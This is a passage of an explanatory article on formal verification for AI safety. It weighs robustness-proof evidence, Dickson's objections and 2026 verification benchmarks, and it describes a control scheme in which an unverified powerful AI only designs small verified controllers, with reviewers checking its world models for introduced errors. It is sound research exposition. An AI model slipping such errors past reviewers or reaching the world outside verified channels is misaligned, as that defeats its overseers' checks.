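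### Which premises do robustness proofs support?

A local robustness proof has the same three parts in a very simple form. The world model says only that the input lies in the perturbation ball, the specification says that the class must not change, and δ is zero. This makes it possible to say which premises the results on robustness support:

| Premise | Evidence from robustness verification |
|---|---|
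| A world model can cover everything relevant that might happen | None. The ball is an assumption about inputs and does not describe what happens after the network answers. |
| A formal specification can exclude harm | None. "The same class" says nothing about consequences, and it can even require a wrong label when the ball is large. |
| A verifier can prove that an AI meets a given specification | Supported for small networks and for some narrow properties of larger ones, but not for frontier models. |
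| People can check proofs from a source they don't trust | Supported for small networks. Certificates can grow exponentially, so checking may become impractical. |
| Developers can turn learned algorithms into code that is easy to verify | Almost none. Robustness verifiers analyse the weights directly. |
| The running system will match the verified one | Not supported by a proof in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors can make such a proof fail on the real program. |

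Robustness research therefore mainly supports the premise about the verifier. Even a fast and complete verifier for frontier models would not show whether the world model and the specification were right.

### The objections

One objection is that nobody can specify harm formally. A rule against a particular chemical is easy to state, but whether an action helps someone cause harm depends on intentions, circumstances and later events. If the specification omits a kind of harm, a system can meet it and still cause that harm. A capable system that pursues a goal may be more likely to find such gaps.

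In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need accurate world models and detailed measurements that we don't have. For example, engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list, but proving that it never makes anything harmful to people would require a model of what each possible sequence does in the human body.

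Errors in the model or specification also limit any numerical guarantee. The total probability of harm is at most

P(the world model is wrong) + P(the specification omits the harm) + δ.

If δ is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the proof cannot justify a bound much below 1%, even with a better verifier.

A third objection is that current methods do not scale to frontier models. Even for GPT-2, each proof covers only one output token. Supporters expect AI to help overcome these limits, but Dickson doubts it will help enough before it becomes dangerous.

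Progress in 2026 has weakened part of Dickson's last argument, because a shortage of people who can write proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Developers used an AI coding agent to build the verifier that came second in the competition, and AI tools wrote much of Murray's machine-checked proof about rounding. But neither result gives us an accurate model of a human body or a society, so Dickson's objection about world models remains.

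### Verifying something smaller

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model doesn't have to describe everything. It can allow more outcomes than are possible, as the car's model does by allowing any wind effect up to 0.5. A specification can also be limited to one task, such as keeping a power grid's voltages within safe limits. This makes the first two objections easier to answer, but the guarantee then covers only that task.

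The reply to the objection about size is to verify what a large model produces instead of the model itself. An advanced AI could design a small controller or write a program, together with a proof that it meets the specification. Only the controller or program would be deployed, and not until an independent checker had accepted the proof. The large model could remain unverified as long as it had no other way to affect the world.

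The competition already includes such small control systems. In the cersyve benchmark, a neural network called a safety certificate marks states of a system as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state meets the safety constraints and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. As with the car, these two facts guarantee safety for an unlimited number of steps. Unlike most robustness proofs, these proofs cover a whole bounded state space. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

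Another benchmark tests the stability of a quadrotor drone's controller, with a network of only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 of them. But the drone's motion is computed by a second neural network, trained to approximate the real equations. The proofs do not cover the errors in that approximation, which is the kind of gap Dickson warns about.

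A power-grid benchmark has a similar limitation. Its designers acknowledge that the changes in demand it tests do not exactly match physical laws. The benchmark's networks predict how to run a grid, and the verifier checks how badly a prediction could violate the grid's physical and operating limits when demand changes. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems and proved 62 properties.

Aviation engineers also place checks around networks they cannot verify. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A separate monitoring program predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the two routes and chooses between them. One of the demonstrations used a deliberately defective network. With this design, engineers can concentrate their proofs on the monitoring program and the backup planner, though safety still depends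 on accurate predictions of where the aircraft will go.

A checker can confirm that AI-written code meets its specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification matches what people want. This is manageable for a sorting function or a flight controller, but much harder for a general assistant that gives advice, writes messages and acts on the internet, because the assistant's effects depend on how people respond. If an AI also writes the world model, reviewers must check it for errors or omissions the AI may have introduced.

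The dispute therefore depends partly on how much useful work people can divide into tasks with clear specifications and reliable world models. For those tasks, a powerful but unverified AI could design the products, and people would run only the products that had been verified. Current proofs offer no comparable guarantee for work that needs a general model to act directly.
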